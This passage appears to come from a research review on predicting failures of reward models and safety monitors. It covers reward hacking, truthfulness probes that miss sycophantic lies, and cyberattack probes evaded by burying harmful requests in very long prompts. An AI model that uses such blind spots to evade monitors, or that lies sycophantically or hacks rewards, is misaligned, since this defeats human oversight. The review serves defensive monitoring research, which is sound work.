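New labels avoid this problem. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons led to much less overoptimization than the one trained on the first round's 1,000. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement probably came from labeling responses closer to the policy's current outputs. Training on all 4,000 comparisons from the four rounds worked even better. This is some of the best evidence here that drift itself causes failure, though the labels came from a gold reward model and the policy was small.

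### The evidence by measure

| Measure | Setting | Failure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the starting policy | Gao and colleagues: best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a gold reward model | Fall in gold score | Fitted curves predicted the gold score within one method | Coefficients need gold scores, and thresholds change with the method and the reward model |
| Mahalanobis outliers in a bottleneck space | Miao and colleagues: four models, 15 data sets | Repetition, needless refusals and off-topic answers, as marked by GPT-4 | Hacked responses lay much farther away than normal ones | Researchers remapped and filtered the vectors, and outliers in ordinary reward models were unreliable |
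| Euclidean and cosine distance in the same space | Miao and colleagues: Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm | The same | Neither separated hacked responses from normal ones | One model and one data set |
| Cosine distance to the labeled set | Sahoo and colleagues: three DPO settings | Ensemble disagreement | Closer policies had more disagreement | Three points, and a faulty measure of hacking |
| Last-layer uncertainty | Zhang and colleagues: synthetic setup with known rewards | Gap between predicted and true reward | Uncertainty followed the gap | Misses flaws that the last layer doesn't represent |
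| Average or lowest score of an ensemble | Wolf and colleagues: four rounds of training | Fall in gold score | Helped with the larger reward models, while averaging the smaller ones did not | Members can share an error |
| Error in predicting hidden states | Yu and colleagues: best of 512 answers on three reasoning sets | Wrong final answers | Final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.5% to 81.1% | May partly detect missing formatting |
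| MMD between scores | Wolf and colleagues: four rounds of training | Mismatch with the gold model | Rose at high KL | Needs gold scores and ignores which response got which score |
| Drift from pretrained hidden states | Le and colleagues: six preference data sets | Lower accuracy on other data sets | Limiting drift was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons | Tests a remedy, not a prediction |

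## Which measures predict monitor failure

Researchers can often test monitors more directly than reward models, because they can build test sets with known answers, such as statements that are definitely true or false. To predict failure, some have tried comparing the new data with the labeled data, using the distances from earlier sections, and others have tried comparing a probe with a second probe trained on the new data. Comparing probes has predicted failure far more accurately but, unlike comparing data, it needs labels from the new distribution.

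### Comparing two probes

Suppose a lab trains one linear probe, with direction $u$, on the labeled set and another, with direction $v$, on labeled texts from a new source. If $u$ and $v$ point the same way, the first probe should work on the new source. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor test of this because it counts every direction equally, including those along which the texts vary too little to affect the scores much.

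Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the new data:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}.$$

Since $u^\top \Sigma v$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores, MCS is the correlation between those scores on the new texts. It therefore stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, if the probes' weights change to match.

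For example, let the new data have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0 but an MCS of 0.9998, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. The probes (1, 100) and (−1, 100) have a cosine of 0.9998 but an MCS of 0.

### Lies that truthfulness probes missed

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to tell true statements from false ones, using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The probes also worked on some tests in which the model itself lied, such as a role-play about insider trading.

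They failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one kind, sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question, then answered it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the response counted as a lie.

For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then counted as a lie because it went against what the user expected. The low AUROC is partly due to these labels, since a perfect detector of false statements would score 0 on this test. In the reverse direction, a probe trained on these inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which looks like concept shift.

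Sycophantic lying is harder to explain away. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one, so one direction works for all of them, but training on a single kind of statement did not find it. Chat training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A lab that trains its model further should therefore retest its probes, even if it still uses them on the same texts.

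True and false statements were thoroughly mixed along the directions of greatest variance, so a PCA plot of unlabeled activations would mostly show differences that these probes don't use.

### How well MCS matched the failures

Across all pairs of truthfulness data sets, MCS explained 98% of the variance in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), while ordinary cosine explained 56%. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, whether the probe transferred well or badly. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly in fewer than 100 directions, so the other directions mostly added noise to the comparison.

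In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the test to 24 data sets, ten about truthfulness, six about gender and eight about general language tasks, such as classifying sentiment or topic. They computed MCS on one half of the new data and AUROC on the other.

| Task | Model | $R^2$ with MCS | $R^2$ with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
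| Truthfulness | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Gender | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The results were similar in three other layers of the largest model. The correlations between coordinates were essential. When the researchers used only each coordinate's variance, $R^2$ on the general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage made almost no difference, so a lab with few texts can use it safely.

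### Why the relation is almost a straight line

The June paper explains the pattern through the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data,

$$s = \frac{u^\top \delta}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{within}}\, u}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance within a class. In other words, $s$ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, in units of the spread within each class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each are Gaussian, then

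$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

The reference probe $v$ is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, $z$. Ying and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}},$$

which approaches $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ as $z$ grows. Both AUROC and MCS are S-shaped functions of $s$, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. Plotted against each other, they give almost a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$ at the center.

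| $s$ | MCS for large $z$ | AUROC | Straight line, $0.5 + 0.56 \cdot \mathrm{MCS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The formula also makes the result less surprising. When $z$ is large, the reference probe separates the classes so well that its score is nearly a copy of the label. MCS is then nearly the correlation between the old probe's scores and the true labels, so MCS and AUROC both measure how well the old probe separates the classes. A lab with enough labels to train the reference probe could use them to compute the old probe's AUROC directly.

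MCS is more useful for diagnosing a monitor failure than for predicting one. If the reference probe works but has a low MCS with the old probe, the activations still contain the information and the old probe uses the wrong direction, so retraining should help. If the reference probe fails too, the lab may need another layer or a different kind of monitor.

### Four conditions that break it

The linear relationship between MCS and AUROC depends on using the total covariance to compute MCS. With the within-class covariance, MCS equals $s/z$ exactly, so it is linear in $s$ while AUROC is still S-shaped, and $R^2$ in the main setting falls from 0.98 to 0.83.

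The reference probe also has to be close to Fisher's direction. Logistic regression is close enough, but using the difference between the two class means, a simpler and popular probe, lowers $R^2$ to 0.79.

The third condition is that the new task is easy for the best linear probe. If $z = 1$, even a probe with an MCS of 1 has an AUROC of only 0.76, because no linear probe can do better. Tasks of different difficulty then follow lines with different slopes. In simulations with $z$ between 0.1 and 2, $R^2$ was 0.67 for all the tasks together. In the real data, $z$ was always above 20, though overfitting may partly explain such high values, since many data sets had fewer texts than coordinates.

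Class imbalance probably causes the most trouble for monitors, because unwanted behavior is usually rare. By the same theory, a probe with $s = 2$ and an AUROC of 0.92 has an MCS of 0.71 when half the texts are positive, but about 0.13 when 0.4% are. In simulations with shares of positives from 50% down to 0.4%, $R^2$ was 0.84. A lab shouldn't compare MCS values from data sets with very different shares of positives.

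With only unlabeled outputs, a lab can still estimate $\Sigma$ but not the reference probe. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, but have not tested this. The lab can also compute the MCS between two monitors it already has, which is the correlation between their scores. A drop from its value on the labeled set is a reason to investigate but proves little, because under the assumptions above, two probes that each have an AUROC of 0.95 can have scores that correlate at only 0.15. A high correlation doesn't prove accuracy either, for the same reason that agreement within an ensemble of reward models doesn't.

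### When closer text is harder to detect

Distances between data need no new labels, but they have been much worse at predicting monitor failure. To test them, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. They then ran the detectors on 200 answers from each of five other language models, in each of two collections of questions. They also measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's, using one 64-coordinate DeBERTa representation and treating each set of answers as Gaussian.

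Detectors tended to lose less AUROC on more distant models, the opposite of what should happen if distance predicted failure. The rank correlations between distance and AUROC loss were −0.30 and −0.44 for KL divergence, and −0.37 and −0.32 for the Wasserstein distance. The Fréchet distance adds no evidence because it was the square of the Wasserstein distance and so gave the same correlations. The table shows the results for the BERT detector on the first collection.

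| Source of the new text | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.471 | 0.682 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.015 | 0.808 | 0.023 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.105 | 0.822 | −0.003 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.019 | 0.934 | 0.006 |

This is weak evidence that greater distance predicts less failure. Each correlation covers 25 detector-model pairs but only five distinct distances, so the single p-value below 0.05 overstates the certainty. Most losses were also small. In the published figures for the first collection, they ranged from −0.046 to 0.085, where a negative loss means the detector did better on the new model.

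Still, a model whose text is closer to ChatGPT's could be harder to detect if its text is also closer to human text. Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for each source, with an average of 0 for human text and 2 for ChatGPT's, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A new model with an average of 4 is 2 away from ChatGPT, and its AUROC is 0.998. A new model with an average of 1 is only 1 away from ChatGPT, but its AUROC is 0.76. The distance to the labeled positives (ChatGPT's text) doesn't show whether the new text has moved toward the negatives (human text).

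The worst failure in the study came from how the DeBERTa detector scored human-written answers. On the second collection of questions, its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.61, whichever model wrote the AI answers. It gave the human answers an average probability of 0.85 of being AI-written, compared with 0.23 in the first collection. Distances between two sets of AI-written answers can't be used to detect this failure, because they don't include the human answers.

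A lab with unlabeled outputs should therefore measure their distance to both the harmful and the harmless labeled texts. A small distance to either set still doesn't guarantee that the monitor will work on those outputs.

### Distance within one kind of shift

Distance did better in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), a study of detectors that look for security flaws in code. Accuracy fell as the code's distance from the training data increased. Distances computed with one model, CodeBERT, also tracked the errors of a separately trained detector based on Qwen2.5-Coder, even though that detector's average confidence hardly changed.

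The pattern did not hold across different kinds of shift. Code from a later period was furthest from the training data, but code from other projects caused the largest drop in accuracy. The researchers conclude that a large distance is necessary for a severe loss of accuracy but doesn't guarantee one. The example with human and AI-written text shows that a large distance isn't always necessary.

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) gives some further support for using similarity as a rough guide. Training monitors on other classification tasks sometimes recovered much of the benefit of training on the target task, and the most similar domain, cyber harm, helped most.

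A lab could reasonably use distance from the training data to decide which responses from one source to label first. It has much less reason to treat a smaller average distance as evidence that one batch is safer than another, especially if the batches differ from the training data in different ways.

### When the same direction no longer indicates an error

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They measured how well each probe ranked answers by reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. The table gives results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows a baseline that requires no training and uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

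| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Other data sets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer and last-layer probes performed fairly similarly on familiar data, but the last-layer probe was sometimes worse than chance on new data. For long answers, even the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain but not consistently between domains.

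A new linear probe trained on each data set could still do well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between the activations and correctness had changed. In two-dimensional projections chosen to separate good answers from bad ones in the training data, good and bad answers from a different task overlapped almost completely. Distances between unlabeled activations can't detect this or any other concept shift.

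Part of the drop depends on how the answers are graded. The main results use an automatic measure of factual consistency. Under that measure, the middle-layer probe kept 56% of its original score after training on several data sets from a different task. It kept 71% when another language model judged the answers instead.

Stacey and colleagues also tested a way to use distance without new labels. Their method combines the middle-layer probe with the answer probability, and gives the answer probability more weight as the answer's Mahalanobis distance from the training data increases. Once that distance exceeds the median for the training data, the method uses only the answer probability. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 on the mildest shift and 0.57 on the other three.

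Those last three scores are the same as for the answer probability alone. Distance worked well enough for deciding when to abandon the probe, but the results depended on having a reliable fallback. For long answers, the answer probability was no better than chance, and the combination scored only 0.20 on familiar data, where the probe alone scored 0.32. A lab can use distance as a switch if it has a dependable fallback. Otherwise, it would be safer to send the distant outputs to people.

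Sometimes the lab only needs to know the model's average accuracy. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) finds that estimates of this average can be good even when a predictor is near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if 70% of answers are correct and the predictor gives every answer a probability of 0.7, the average estimate is exactly right but the AUROC is 0.5. The estimate still depends on the probabilities staying accurate after a shift.

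### Short training texts and long inputs

Google DeepMind researchers encountered a more visible shift, in prompt length, when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. They made the long attacks by adding large amounts of code to a harmful request, which they placed at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

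| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest score over tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it still averages over the whole prompt. Taking the highest token score prevents this dilution but gives many more chances for a false alarm. The fourth probe in the table takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which cost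 22 times as much.

These probes read users' prompts, but the same dilution could affect a probe that reads long responses. It also affects mean-pooled distances. A long prompt with a hidden attack would have almost the same average vector as the same prompt without the attack, so the distances for both might be unusually large but couldn't be used to tell the prompts apart.

The lab can easily detect a change in length without labels, and it can test the effect of that change without labeling new outputs. It can insert known harmful passages into long, harmless texts and measure how many the monitor catches. This test would have exposed both failing probes immediately, though it doesn't reveal new kinds of harm.

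### Fewer failures that are harder to catch

A monitor can also miss a larger share of failures because the model has improved. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated robot that places a cube in a tray. The monitor was a fixed vision-language model that judged from an image of the outcome whether the robot had succeeded. They trained the robot's policy only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. The monitor had no influence on training, so reward hacking can't explain the result.

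The main failure was a hover, in which the robot still held the cube above the tray floor. A low camera clearly shows the gap under the cube when the cube is above the tray's rim, but the rim can hide the gap when the cube is lower. In a separate test, the monitor accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

| Average over 20 runs | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
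| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| Share of hovers accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training made undetected hovers much rarer, but the monitor accepted half of those that remained. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift. The monitor itself did not change. Even if it had accepted hovers above and below the rim at the same rates as for the untrained policy, the change in the mix of hovers would have raised its overall acceptance rate to about 48%.

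The effect may be specific to this setup. The policy had only a few adjustable settings and used the same height setting for successful placements and hovers, so learning to place the cube lower also lowered the hovers. Repeatedly refitting the policy to all its attempts, good and bad, already raised the acceptance rate to 41.4%. The trained policy also produced only 175 hovers. A language model could plausibly behave similarly, for example by no longer inventing whole events while still getting an occasional date wrong, but this experiment doesn't test that.

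Distances between whole samples would be a poor guide to monitor failure here, because 97% of the trained policy's attempts were successes and the distances would mostly measure how those successes had changed. The number of alarms is also ambiguous, since it falls both when a model makes fewer mistakes and when its mistakes become harder to detect.

Random checks also become less informative as the model improves. Among 300 attempts, people would find an average of 15 accepted hovers from the untrained policy but fewer than 3 from the trained one. An earlier set of test cases had missed the problem because all its hovers were above the rim. A lab therefore needs difficult test cases, close to the boundary between success and failure, as well as a random sample of new outputs.
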